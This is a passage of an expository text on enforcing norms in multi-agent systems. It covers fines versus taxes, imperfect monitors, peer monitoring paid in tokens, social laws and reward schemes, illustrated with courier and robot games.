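$$pf \ge g, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad f \ge \frac{g}{p}.$$

In the courier game, driving Dirty gains a courier 1 whatever its rival does. If the city detects one Dirty trip in four, the fine must be at least 4 to offset this gain. A fine of exactly 4 has an expected value of 1 and, like a tax of exactly 1, gives the city only a weak implementation. With a fine of 6, the expected fine is 1.5. A lone Dirty driver then expects 2.5, compared with 3 for driving Clean. Two Dirty drivers expect −0.5 each, and either could get 0 by switching to Clean. The only equilibrium is for both to drive Clean, so nobody pays a fine.

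Detection and fines can substitute for each other. If one violation in ten is detected, the fine must be at least 10. If only one in a hundred is detected, it must be at least 100, which works only if the couriers can pay that much. The calculation assumes that agents care only about the average outcome. The fine could be somewhat lower for a courier who dislikes risk, but it would have to be higher for one who enjoys it.

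Grossi and colleagues warn that norms lose their force if the system imposes sanctions without reason. A small change to the condition shows why. If the monitor also mistakes Clean vans for Dirty ones with probability $q$, a courier who complies expects to pay $qf$, and the condition becomes

$$(p-q)\,f \ge g.$$

With $p = 1/4$ and $q = 1/8$, the minimum fine rises from 4 to 8. If the monitor fines both kinds of driver equally often, no fine is large enough.

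A fine that is too low can do damage beyond the norm it was meant to support. Grossi and colleagues note in their work on the blocks world that a norm agents ignore may undermine their faith in the whole normative system. Very high penalties have a different drawback. If the fine for a first Dirty trip takes everything a courier owns, the city has no penalty left to deter a second.

### Whether a sanctioned norm is only an incentive

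One objection to treating norms and incentives as separate tools comes from the deterrence condition, which depends only on the product of the fine and the probability of detection. A fine of 6 that the city collects one time in four has the same effect on the couriers' expected payoffs as a tax of 1.5 that it always collects. If only payoffs matter, a norm backed by penalties is a kind of incentive, and only regimentation is different.

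Bulling and Dastani's model supports the objection. The agents' preferences can refer only to ordinary facts, not to the separate labels that mark violations. A driver can care about "fine50" but not about "violPark". If the principal dropped the label and attached the fine directly to parking without payment, the resulting game and its equilibria would be the same. Grossi and colleagues also say that norms can be seen as one of several possible incentives.

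Lawyers and economists have long distinguished prices from sanctions. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) defined a price as what people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as what they suffer for doing something forbidden. The difference affects behaviour when people can choose how much of something to do. Suppose a courier saves $4x - x^2$ by letting its van emit an amount $x$ of soot. Without intervention, it emits 2, which gives the largest saving, 4. If the city charges 2 per unit, the courier emits 1, because beyond that point extra soot saves less than it costs. If the city mistakenly charges 1 per unit, the courier emits 1.5.

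Now suppose the city forbids emissions above 1 and detects every violation. The courier saves 3 by emitting 1 and at most 4 by emitting more, so any fine over 1, whether 2 or 20, keeps its emissions at 1. A price therefore suits a city that knows how much harm each unit does. If the city has only a rough idea of the harm but knows how much soot is acceptable, a sanction is more suitable.

This difference matters to a designer, but it does not answer the objection. A fine that starts at a limit is still a schedule of payments, and a tax with the same sudden jump would have the same effect. The original courier game offers a choice of only two vans, so there the fine and the tax do not differ even in shape.

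A prohibition can also change what people expect of one another, and it may not need a penalty to do so. In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Cooter (1998) considers a community where people do better by breaking a norm than by following it when more than 25% of people break it, and worse when fewer do. Universal compliance and universal violation are then both stable. If everyone is breaking the norm, nobody gains by being the first to comply, but if 76% switch together, the rest will follow. A new law can cause this switch without enforcement if enough people obey it out of respect. Cooter suggests that smoking bans in American airports and laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their animals worked this way.

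The effect depends on there being more than one equilibrium. Where there is only one, Cooter expects an unenforced law to bring modest benefits at best. In the single-round courier game, the only equilibrium is for both couriers to drive Dirty, so a ban without a penalty would not change the behaviour of a courier that cares only about its payoff. In repeated play, it is an equilibrium for both to drive Clean for ever and also for both to drive Dirty for ever, and a ban could lead each courier to expect the other to drive Clean. Bulling and Dastani's model does not include this effect, because a norm set without sanction rules does not change any of the states. A tax might also influence expectations, but less clearly, because a courier can take a tax on Dirty vans to mean that the city expects many couriers to pay it and keep driving them.

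### Obeying without calculating

People may also comply because they regard the norm as binding. Cooter describes such people as having internalised the norm, which attaches a psychological penalty to breaking it. If this penalty is $c$, the deterrence condition becomes

$$pf + c \ge g.$$

For a courier with $c = 1/2$ and a one-in-four chance of detection, the minimum fine falls from 4 to 2. The prohibition creates the payoff $c$, and a tax of the same size would not, so the principal cannot swap one for the other and expect the same behaviour. An economist could still say that $c$ is just another payoff, and in that sense the objection holds.

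The evidence that many people have such a motive is strong. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, gave online participants 20 units of money, which shrank by one unit per second while they moved a circle across a screen. The rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Participants were alone and anonymous, breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty, and waiting cost about half their money. Even so, 70% waited, as did 58% in a version that first tested whether participants understood what waiting would cost them. The deterrence condition with $p = 0$ and $c = 0$ predicts that nobody would wait.

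Across experiments with 14,034 participants in total, Gächter and colleagues traced most of the compliance to unconditional respect for rules and to beliefs about what other people do and approve of. Incentives raised compliance further but explained less of it. Seeing others break the rule made participants moderately more likely to break it. The stakes were small, so the results do not show how many couriers would give up a quarter of their income to obey a ban. Even in this setting, 30 to 42% of participants broke the rule, so a principal who needs everyone to comply still has to deter violations.

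Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, go further and question whether people who follow a norm weigh it against other considerations at all. They draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a legal norm is an "exclusionary reason", meaning that people who accept the authority behind it stop reconsidering the reasons the norm was meant to settle, rather than treating it as one more reason to weigh.

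Hoeft and colleagues ran an experiment in which one participant made a choice that affected another. The first participant knew their own payoffs and could look up the other's, which depended on chance. The experimenters gave some participants no norm and told others to make either the choice that benefited themselves or the one that required a sacrifice. Participants mostly followed both norms. They also looked up the other person's payoffs less often than participants without a norm, even when looking was free. If they had been weighing costs and benefits, the norm requiring a sacrifice should have reduced their searching much less than the convenient one, but it did not.

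Hoeft and colleagues infer that a fine should produce more compliance than a tax, because only the fine comes with an obligation. Their experiment did not compare the two directly. People can come to treat a fine as a fee, as parents did in a study of day-care centres.

Developers can build software agents of either kind, and Yan and colleagues review several designs. Agents in the NoA architecture discard any action that would violate a norm they have adopted, before they consider what it would gain them. Agents in a framework by Fagundes and colleagues weight the penalty for a violation by the probability of detection, as in the deterrence condition. In an open system, the principal may not know which kind will join. It therefore can't rely on respect for norms and has to set the fine at $g/p$ or more to deter the agents that calculate.

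## When a norm cannot be enforced

A principal that controls which actions the agents have can enforce a norm by regimentation. Any other principal needs sanctions, which have four requirements. The principal must be able to see violations. It must be able to trace each violation to an agent that cannot escape the penalty by coming back under a new name. The penalty must be large enough to deter and possible to collect. Whoever enforces the norm must gain by doing so.

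A principal who cannot control agents' actions needs all four, and lacking even one can leave a norm unenforced. Lacking some of them makes taxes as well as fines ineffective, so Najib and Perelli's claim that incentives work where norms fail does not always hold.

### Control over the available actions

A city cannot lock up vans it does not own, but even a principal with full control over every step can fail to enforce a norm. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) shows this by studying guards, devices that read what has happened so far and decide which next states to allow. A good guard allows exactly the compliant runs, which is called perfect enforcement, and never leaves the system without a next step.

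Suppose a courier has borrowed a van and must return it, but the norm sets no deadline. The courier complies even by returning it after a thousand days, and violates the norm only by keeping it forever. A guard that leaves every compliant run possible has to let the courier keep the van for one more day, every day, so the courier can keep it forever. A guard that makes the courier return the van within a week enforces the norm but also rules out returning it in the second week, which the norm permits. Alechina and colleagues prove that no guard, even with unlimited computing power, can perfectly enforce a norm that no finite stretch of behaviour can break. The principal can add a deadline, but that makes the norm stricter.

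Norms that forbid certain states outright avoid this problem, but a guard that doesn't look far enough ahead can still fail to enforce them. In one of the paper's examples, a system starts at a fork. One branch is safe forever, while the other is safe for two steps and then leads unavoidably to a forbidden state. A guard that checks only whether the next state is forbidden lets the agents take the second branch, and two steps later it must either allow the violation or halt the system. The principal can prevent this by working out beforehand which states make a violation unavoidable and banning those too. Some more complicated norms cannot be enforced with a list of banned states, and the guard may have to look ahead as far as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state.

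### Seeing violations

Many monitors miss the same violations every time, but the deterrence condition's probability of detection treats misses as random. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout modelled these systematic misses in 2013 by specifying which runs of a system a monitor cannot tell apart. If a run that breaks the norm looks the same as one that complies, the monitor cannot classify either. They also studied how to combine limited monitors into one that detects every violation. For example, a camera might read couriers' number plates but not detect smoke, while a sensor beside it detects smoke but not which van it came from. Checking whether a monitor is good enough for a given norm is no harder than verifying a system against a temporal logic formula.

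*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) defines a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can run on a state. In the paper's example, a road has a limit of 60 miles per hour and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, but the camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. Any car going faster than 70 has broken the limit, so the monitor reports a violation when a car passes at 80. The camera can't distinguish 60 from 70, so the monitor returns "undefined" for both speeds. If the principal fines all these drivers, it punishes some who obeyed the limit. If it fines none of them, no fine can deter anyone from driving at 70, because the probability of detection at that speed is zero.

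Alechina and colleagues propose weakening the norm until the monitor can always determine whether it has been broken. In this example, the new norm forbids only speeds above 70. Anyone who breaks it has also broken the old one, so the principal never punishes a driver unfairly, but it lets those who drive at 70 go unpunished. The general method applies to prohibitions with three parts: a condition that starts the prohibition, the thing forbidden, and a deadline that ends it. The method narrows the condition and the thing forbidden to cases the monitor can identify with certainty, and it ends the prohibition as soon as the deadline might have passed. No other rewriting that avoids unfair punishment detects more violations, although finding the new norm can take exponential time.

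The choice of monitor therefore affects which norm the principal can enforce. On a long motorway, a few accurate cameras can enforce the actual speed limit near each camera, while many cheap, inaccurate ones can enforce a higher limit over more of the road. The paper also mentions a university rule that lecturers must return feedback by a deadline. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but it can't easily check whether the feedback is good, so a lecturer who knows this can write the minimum.

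A principal that cannot change a norm, for instance because it is a law or a contract, can try to detect more violations. Criado and Such (2015) developed algorithms that help monitors reconstruct actions they did not observe. For example, suppose a courier's van is at the depot at nine and across town ten minutes later. If the only route fast enough uses a closed street, the courier must have driven on it. In their evaluation, reconstruction significantly increased the number of violations detected. However, if some inferences were wrong, they would add false alarms, which raise the fine needed for deterrence.

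Replacing the fine with a tax does not help a principal who cannot see violations, since the tax needs the same monitor.

### Tracing a violation to someone who stays

A monitor may trace a violation to an account whose owner then abandons it. Let $c$ be the cost of starting again under a new name. An agent facing a fine $f$ will pay whichever is smaller, so the deterrence condition becomes

$$p \cdot \min(f, c) \ge g.$$

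Suppose a courier can register a new company for 2 and the city detects one Dirty trip in four. The courier gains 1 from driving Dirty, and its expected loss is at most 1/2. A fine of 6 was enough when couriers could not change their names, but now no fine is large enough. The city would have to raise the cost of a new name to at least 4, perhaps by requiring a deposit. Honest newcomers would have to pay the deposit too, and some might stay away.

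The problem is less serious where a name is valuable. A courier with regular customers loses them if it registers again under a new name, so its $c$ may be far above the registration fee.

### A penalty that deters and can be collected

A high fine can make up for rare detection only if the principal can collect it. If the city can take no more than 3 from a courier, it must detect at least one Dirty trip in three to offset the gain of 1. A strong implementation requires a higher rate. If the gain were more than 3, even certain detection would not deter a courier from driving Dirty.

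Collection is harder still if the limit depends on what the violator has just earned. Suppose the city can take at most a courier's earnings for the day. A lone Dirty driver earns 4, and losing all of it one time in four leaves an average of 3, the same as driving Clean. Both driving Clean is therefore an equilibrium if the city detects at least one in four Dirty trips. But when both drive Dirty, each earns only 1, so the city can take only 1. Even if it detects 90% of trips, each courier keeps 0.1 on average, whereas it would earn 0 by switching to Clean. Both driving Dirty remains an equilibrium at any detection rate below 100%, so the fine can sustain Clean driving but cannot bring it about where everybody already drives Dirty.

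Some principals cannot collect fines. An online platform, for example, may have no way to take money from a user, so the worst it can do is close the user's account. The maximum penalty is then the value of staying on the platform, which may be small for someone who planned to leave anyway. A reward is instead limited by what the principal can afford to pay.

### Enforcers who gain by enforcing

Detecting violations takes work, and the deterrence condition doesn't explain why anyone would do it. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) studies a system in which agents monitor one another. Its example is a website with norms against posting content such as copyrighted images or abuse. The operator does not want to pay for checking every post, and it cannot rely on fines to fund the checks because agents can leave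 and rejoin under new names.

The solution is to pay monitors in scrip, tokens useful only within the system. Publishing a post is worth 1 to its author and costs one token. Before a post appears, the author asks for volunteers to check it, and the system picks one at random. Checking takes a small amount of effort, $\alpha$. If the post is good, it appears and the monitor gets nothing. If the post is bad, the system discards it and the monitor receives $1/b$ tokens, where $b$ is the share of bad posts. With one bad post in five, the reward is 5 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post.

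The number of tokens in circulation has to stay constant. If the operator collected the fees and paid the rewards, a lucky run of discoveries would leave the agents with so many tokens that nobody would volunteer, and an unlucky run would leave many unable to post. Authors therefore pay their token to a randomly chosen agent, and a randomly chosen agent with at least $1/b$ tokens pays the monitor. Innocent agents end up paying for other agents' violations, but as long as violations are accidental and equally common for everyone, each agent pays as much on average as it would if violators paid.

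In the equilibrium, agents volunteer whenever they have fewer than $k$ tokens. An agent with plenty of tokens has no reason to work for more, but one that runs out cannot post. Alechina and colleagues prove that if violations are accidental and the agents are numerous and patient enough, there is a $k$ at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategy. Agents then check every post and no bad post appears, so enforcement is perfect.

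This is only a weak implementation, because there is also an equilibrium in which no agent ever volunteers to monitor. Everyone's posts then appear unchecked, and no agent gains by being the only monitor. The operator can publish the equilibrium it prefers and ask the agents to follow it, or threaten to shut down the site if they do not.

An agent cannot cheat this system by rejoining under a new name, because newcomers start with no tokens. If they started with some, an agent could spend them on posts without ever monitoring, then rejoin under another name to get more.

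### Why deliberate violations cannot disappear

Now suppose agents choose whether to post something bad. A bad post is worth $\kappa > 1$ to its author, a good post is worth 1, and a discarded post is worth nothing. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. If monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Monitors would then stop checking, because checking takes effort and would never earn them a token. But if nobody checks, an author gains by submitting a bad post, so perfect enforcement is not an equilibrium. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, adds that when there are no bad posts to find, an agent who did volunteer to monitor would simply report that the post was fine without looking.

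Adding a fine for violators would not change the argument. A heavier penalty gives authors another reason to comply, but if they all do, the monitors still earn nothing, because they are paid only for the violations they find. The operator could pay for every check instead, but it would then need to verify that the monitor had really looked. Outside the model, the operator could also plant bad posts of its own, so that monitors have something to find even when every author complies.

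Violations can still be made as rare as the operator likes. Suppose the system checks each post with probability $1 - 1/\kappa$ and decides whether to check only after the author has submitted it. A bad post gets through with probability $1/\kappa$, so its expected value is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa} \cdot \kappa = 1,$$

the same as for a good post. Authors are indifferent between the two, so submitting bad posts at any particular rate is a best response. The operator chooses a tolerable rate $\beta^*$ and pays $1/\beta^*$ tokens for each bad post found. To keep authors at that rate, it tracks the actual rate $\beta$ and checks posts with probability $1 - \beta^*/(\beta\kappa)$.

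For example, suppose a bad post is worth 2 to its author and the operator tolerates a rate of 1%. At that rate, the operator checks half of all posts and pays monitors 100 tokens for each bad post they find. If the rate rises to 2%, checks rise to 75%, the expected value of a bad post falls to 0.5, and authors submit fewer of them. If the rate falls to 0.8%, checks fall to 37.5%, the expected value rises to 1.25, and authors submit more. The operator needs some agents to try to break the norm, because otherwise the monitors would have no income.

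The system has to check half the posts whether the target violation rate is 1% or 0.01%. If a bad post were worth 10, it would have to check 90% of them. A lower target also makes the monitors' income more erratic. At 0.01%, a monitor earns 10,000 tokens for each violation it finds, but has to check 10,000 posts on average to find one. This erratic income is one reason the result requires patient agents.

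### How well peer monitoring holds up

The proofs apply to systems with sufficiently many agents, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to see how many are needed. They gave the system twice as many tokens as agents, set the volunteering threshold at 5, and made one post in five bad. The theory predicts what share of agents will hold each number of tokens. Over a million rounds with 1,000 agents, the distance between the actual and predicted shares stayed below 0.005. With 100 agents it was about ten times as large, which Alechina and colleagues think may be tolerable in practice.

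The system also recovered quickly from a bad start. When every agent began with either 0 or 9 tokens, the shares came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent. In another version, five agents paid one token each for a discovery, instead of one agent paying all five. This spared agents sudden large losses and made the system settle slightly faster, but more agents had no tokens at any given time. Every simulated agent was programmed to follow the threshold rule, so the simulations support the predictions about tokens, while the evidence that agents would choose to follow the rule comes from the proofs.

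Groups of agents can try to cheat by approving one another's bad posts. In a group of 11 among 1,000 agents, the chance that the system picks a fellow member to monitor a member's post is 1%. If this chance is below the tolerated rate of violations, the operator can adjust the checking rate to allow for it. Otherwise, the operator can require several monitors to agree. With three monitors, the chance that all belong to the author's group is less than one in a million.

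The scheme assumes that a check always detects any violation and that the monitor can prove it to others with almost no effort. The second assumption removes the need to monitor the monitors, since a monitor gains nothing from a false accusation. Copyrighted images may nearly meet these assumptions, but rudeness does not, because reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. The scheme also covers only norms that forbid single actions, not those that regulate a sequence of steps.

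Monitoring may not be worthwhile even where it works. When violations are accidental, it increases total welfare only if the harm from each bad post exceeds $(b + \alpha)/b$. If one post in five is bad ($b = 0.2$) and the checking cost is $\alpha = 0.1$, this threshold is 1.5 times the value of a post to its author.

### Compliance as a game

A principal who cannot punish agents can still ask which norms they would choose to follow. *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) treats this choice as a game in which each agent decides, before the system starts, whether to commit to a proposed law, knowing that the others face the same decision.

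In his example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over. Each agent has goals ranked from 0 to 8, the highest being to always hold the resource. Its score is the rank of the highest goal the system guarantees. Without a law, both score 4, because the system guarantees only that it will always be possible for each agent to get the resource back.

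The proposed law requires the holder to hand over the resource every time. If both agents comply, they take turns and each scores 6. If only one complies, the other can keep the resource permanently once it has it, scoring 7 while the complying agent stays at 4. The table shows the change in each agent's score, with agent 1 first.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
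| **Agent 1 does not** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer universal compliance to having no law, but each would do even better if only the other complied. Universal compliance is therefore not an equilibrium, although the other three combinations of complying and not complying are. Ågotnes calls a law a Nash implementation if universal compliance with it is an equilibrium. A principal with this kind of law needs no sanctions, but deciding whether such a law exists is NP-complete even for two agents.

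### Norms that survive some violations

A principal often does not need full compliance. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) point out that agents may break a norm by accident, for instance because a message about it fails to arrive. They ask how much non-compliance there can be before a norm stops achieving its purpose, and they return to the subject in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2009).

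Suppose three courier companies serve a town, and smog forms whenever more than 20 Dirty vans are on the road. Company A has 20 vans, and B and C have 10 each. The city bans Dirty vans. If A complies, the ban prevents smog whatever B and C do, because together they have only 20 vans. If A does not comply, the ban prevents smog only if both B and C do.

Ågotnes and colleagues analyse robustness in several ways. One is to find groups whose compliance is sufficient or necessary. Here, A alone is sufficient, as are B and C together, and no single company is necessary. Another is to find what proportion of the agents must comply. Any two of the three companies are enough, but a single company is enough only if it is A. The most general approach is to write the condition as a logical formula, here "A complies, or B and C both comply".

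A norm that still works when some agents break it can be useful even if it cannot be enforced on everyone. If the city can fine A but has no power over B and C, it can still prevent smog, though A may object that it bears the whole cost while its rivals carry on as before. By contrast, a rule that robots keep to the right of a path can withstand few violations, since one robot on the left can cause a collision.

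### Norms that need no outside enforcer

Once most robots keep right, a robot gains nothing by keeping left. Suppose two courier robots meet in a narrow street, and each earns 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they block each other. Both keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. A norm that picks one of these equilibria is a convention, and self-interest is enough to sustain it. The principal only has to get all the robots to expect each other to keep to the same side, and a law without penalties may be enough for that, as in Cooter's examples.

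Self-interest can equally sustain a worse convention, such as keeping left where the road is better on the right.

A convention cannot help the couriers with their choice of van if they meet only once. If they meet every day, each can threaten to drive Dirty forever once the other does, and this threat always works if they judge their results by mean payoff. Real couriers are usually less patient. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight a courier gives to the next day's payoff relative to today's. The day after that has weight $\delta^2$, and so on.

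If both couriers make the threat, one that always drives Clean earns 3 a day, for a total of $3/(1-\delta)$. One that switches to Dirty earns 4 today and 1 on every later day. Staying Clean is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

The couriers can therefore keep each other Clean if they value the next day at least one third as much as the present one. This weight can also represent the probability that they will meet again, in which case a one-in-three chance each day of meeting the next makes the threat just strong enough.

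Retaliation solves two of the problems with fines. The city does not need to collect anything, because the penalty is the loss of future profits. Couriers also have a motive to punish, since driving Dirty is the best response to a rival that drives Dirty. In other settings, punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so players may need another reason to carry out the threat. Alechina and colleagues mention simulations by Robert Axelrod in which players punished both violators and anyone who failed to punish violators.

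The couriers still have to see what their rivals do. If a courier notices a rival's Dirty trip only with probability $p$, the threshold rises to

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+2p}.$$

If each Dirty trip has a one-in-four chance of being noticed, the threat works only if couriers give the next day at least two thirds the weight of the present one, twice the weight needed when every Dirty trip is noticed. If nobody ever notices, the threat fails for any $\delta$ below 1. It also fails, however good the monitoring, for a courier that is about to close its business and so gives no weight to the next day.

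## Rewards from a principal who cannot command

A trade association may want its member couriers to drive Clean vans but have no power to ban Dirty ones or fine anyone. It can still offer them money if they trust it to pay, and Monderer and Tennenholtz work out how little it needs to spend.

The principal sees which actions the agents take and can promise any agent a payment for any combination of actions. The model assumes only that the agents trust these promises and avoid dominated strategies. Promises implement an outcome if they make each agent's part in that outcome its only undominated strategy. They form a k-implementation if the principal then has to pay at most $k$ in total. Payments promised for outcomes that do not occur add nothing to $k$, so the principal can make them very large, as long as the agents still believe it could pay.

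### Promises that nobody collects

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's opening example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. A provider that serves both agents is worth half as much to each.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The principal wants the agents to use different providers. Both ways of doing so are already equilibria, but agents that cannot consult each other may both pick the fast provider and earn 3 each. The principal therefore promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one.

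If agent 2 uses the fast provider, agent 1 now earns 13 by using it too and 4 by using the slow one. If agent 2 uses the slow provider, agent 1 earns 6 with the fast one and 2 with the slow one. The fast provider is therefore dominant for agent 1. The slow provider is dominant for agent 2, which earns 4 with it instead of 3 if agent 1 uses the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 uses the slow one. The agents end up on different providers, and the principal owes nothing.

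A city could settle the convention for robots in a narrow street in the same way, by promising 2 to any robot that keeps right while the other keeps left. A robot then earns more by keeping right than by keeping left, getting 1 rather than 0 if the other robot keeps right, and 2 rather than 1 if the other keeps left. Both robots therefore keep right, and the city pays nothing.

### The price of an outcome

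Suppose the principal wants outcome $z$, in which agent $i$ plays $z_i$ and the others play $z_{-i}$. Paying agent $i$ for anything else would only make $z_i$ less attractive, so the cheapest promises reward it only for playing $z_i$. Let $V_i(x_{-i})$ be its payment for doing so when the others play $x_{-i}$. For $z_i$ to be at least as good as every alternative, this payment must cover the agent's best gain from switching:

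$$V_i(x_{-i}) \ge \max_{x_i}\,\bigl[u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(z_i, x_{-i})\bigr] \quad \text{for every } x_{-i}.$$

If the promises work, the others play $z_{-i}$, and the principal pays only in that case. In every other case it can promise more than the minimum at no cost, which makes $z_i$ strictly better there and therefore dominant. The price of the outcome is the sum of the payments that fall due:

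$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\,\bigl[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z_i, z_{-i})\bigr].$$

Each term is the most that one agent could gain by deviating alone from the target.

When both couriers drive Clean, each could gain 1 by switching to Dirty, so the price of keeping both Clean is 2. The association pays each courier 1 if both drive Clean, and promises 2 to a courier that drives Clean while its rival drives Dirty. A courier then earns 4 with either van if its rival drives Clean, but if its rival drives Dirty, it earns 2 with the Clean van and 1 with the Dirty one. Dirty is now a dominated strategy, and the association pays 2 in total, half of what it would pay if it gave every Clean driver a flat reward of 2.

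A budget of exactly 2 leaves a courier indifferent between Clean and Dirty when its rival drives Clean. One courier driving Clean and the other Dirty is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, and the implementation is only weak, in the sense used for the tax of exactly 1. If the association pays each courier slightly more than 1 for driving Clean, Clean is better whatever its rival does, and the implementation is strong.

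The price is 0 exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by deviating alone. A trusted principal can therefore make any equilibrium of a finite game dominant without paying anything, provided there are at least two agents and each has a choice. Monderer and Tennenholtz see this as a reason to take Nash equilibrium seriously as a recommendation as well as a prediction.

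If the association would accept one Dirty van, it can aim for A driving Clean and B driving Dirty. A could gain 1 by deviating and B could gain nothing, so the price falls to 1. In larger games, a principal that would accept any of several outcomes has to work out which strategies to eliminate, which is NP-hard. The original proof of this contained an error, but *Game Implementation* (2022) established the result even for two players and a budget of zero.

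The principal can also share the benefits more fairly. The promises in the provider example always favor agent 1. The principal could instead toss a coin, privately recommend the fast provider to one agent and the slow one to the other, and promise a large payment to an agent that follows its recommendation when the other does not. Following the recommendation is then dominant, each agent averages 5, and the principal again pays nothing. The method works for every correlated equilibrium, which is a random pattern of recommendations that each agent is willing to follow if it expects the others to.

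### Mistakes, collusion and private information

If agents make mistakes, the principal may owe expensive payments that it promised but didn't expect to make. For example, if agent 2 uses the fast provider by accident, the principal owes agent 1 a payment of 10.

The agents can also trigger the payment on purpose. If both use the fast provider, they earn 13 and 3, a total of 16, instead of 6 and 4. Agent 2 loses only 1, so agent 1 can compensate it and keep most of the payment of 10. The model leaves out such deals, as well as rival principals who make competing promises.

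Private information can make an outcome impossible to implement, however large the principal's budget. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, the principal wants an agent to choose action U after one private signal and D after another. This is already an equilibrium, but to make it dominant, the principal's promises must also work when the other agent does something unexpected. In that case, D is worth 7 more than U after the first signal, and U is worth 1 more than D after the second. The principal would have to promise at least 7 more for U than for D after the first signal, and at least 1 more for D than for U after the second. No promise meets both conditions, and the principal has to make the same promise in both cases because it cannot see the signal.

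The model also assumes that agents spot dominated strategies at once. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers agents that learn as they play. The principal knows only that each agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, where regret is how much more the agent would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The principal can steer them with payments whose average per round also shrinks towards zero. It cannot guarantee success if the total must stay below a fixed limit, because a learner can ignore a limited sum for ever without building up much regret.

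### Rewards in endless games

In the games that Gutierrez and colleagues study, play never ends, each agent maximises its mean payoff, and the principal wants the run to satisfy a temporal logic formula. A reward scheme $\kappa$ gives each agent $i$ a whole number $\kappa_i(s) \ge 0$ whenever the game is in state $s$. The principal has a budget $\beta$, and the scheme has to satisfy

$$\sum_i \sum_s \kappa_i(s) \le \beta.$$

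The budget limits the rewards the principal offers, not the total the agent collects. A reward of 1 in some state uses 1 unit of the budget, even if the agent returns to that state forever and collects the reward each time.

To find out which runs the agents might settle on, the principal needs their punishment values. An agent's punishment value in a state is the highest mean payoff it can secure from there if all the others do their best to hold it down. A run can result from an equilibrium exactly when there is a level $z_i$ for each agent that meets two conditions:

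- Whenever agent $i$ might deviate, the others can hold it to $z_i$ or less afterwards.
- The run itself pays agent $i$ at least $z_i$.

The agents can sustain such a run the way the couriers sustain Clean driving, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates from it. In any other run, some agent would have a reason to deviate.

Suppose the state in the repeated courier game records which vans the couriers last drove, and the association wants both couriers to drive Clean every day from some day on. The table gives courier A's daily payoff under two reward schemes. The flat scheme pays 2 for every Clean trip. The compensating scheme pays 2 for a Clean trip when the rival also drives Clean, and 5 when the rival drives Dirty. Courier B's payoffs are symmetrical.

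| | No rewards | Flat scheme | Compensating scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Clean | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A Clean, B Dirty | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| A Dirty, B Clean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both Dirty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A's punishment value** | **1** | **2** | **5** |

In repeated play, the flat scheme has the same weakness as the tax of 2. The couriers could take turns driving Dirty, because each would then average 3, more than its punishment value of 2.

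Under the compensating scheme, A earns 5 on every Clean day whatever B does, so B can no longer punish A. A courier that keeps driving Dirty averages less than 5 and would gain by switching to Clean permanently. So in every equilibrium both couriers drive Clean from some day on, and the implementation is strong.

The compensating scheme uses 14 units of the budget, because the association promises each courier 2 in one state and 5 in another. The flat scheme uses 8. Once both couriers drive Clean, the association pays 4 a day under either scheme, and the promise of 5 goes uncollected, as in the provider example.

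### Finding a reward scheme

With $m$ combinations of agent and state, the number of schemes within budget $\beta$ is

$$\binom{\beta+m}{m}.$$

The courier game has two agents and four states, so $m = 8$, and a budget of 14 already allows 319,770 schemes.

The procedure of Gutierrez and colleagues guesses a scheme and a punishment for each agent, then computes the levels $z_i$ and deletes every move at which some agent could deviate and get more than its level. For weak implementation, it searches the rest of the game for a run that satisfies the formula and gives every agent a payoff of at least $z_i$. For strong implementation, it checks that the changed game has an equilibrium run and that no such run violates the formula. A real computer cannot guess, so in the worst case it has to work through the possible schemes and punishments.

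Both problems are PSPACE-complete when the principal can use any formula of Linear Temporal Logic. They become easier for a restricted class called GR(1), whose formulas have the form "if these conditions hold infinitely often, then so do those". Weak implementation is then NP-complete and strong implementation is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Whether a GR(1) formula holds depends only on which states the run keeps visiting, so the procedure can search for a suitable cycle by solving linear equations and inequalities.

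A principal may also want to find the smallest budget that works. For weak implementation with GR(1) formulas, this is as hard as finding the shortest tour in the travelling salesman problem.

Punishment values also explain why the bonuses separate the two robots on the grid. Neither robot can affect the other's reward, so the bonus raises each robot's punishment value from ½ to 1, and only its subsidised route gives that much.

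### Who benefits from the rewards

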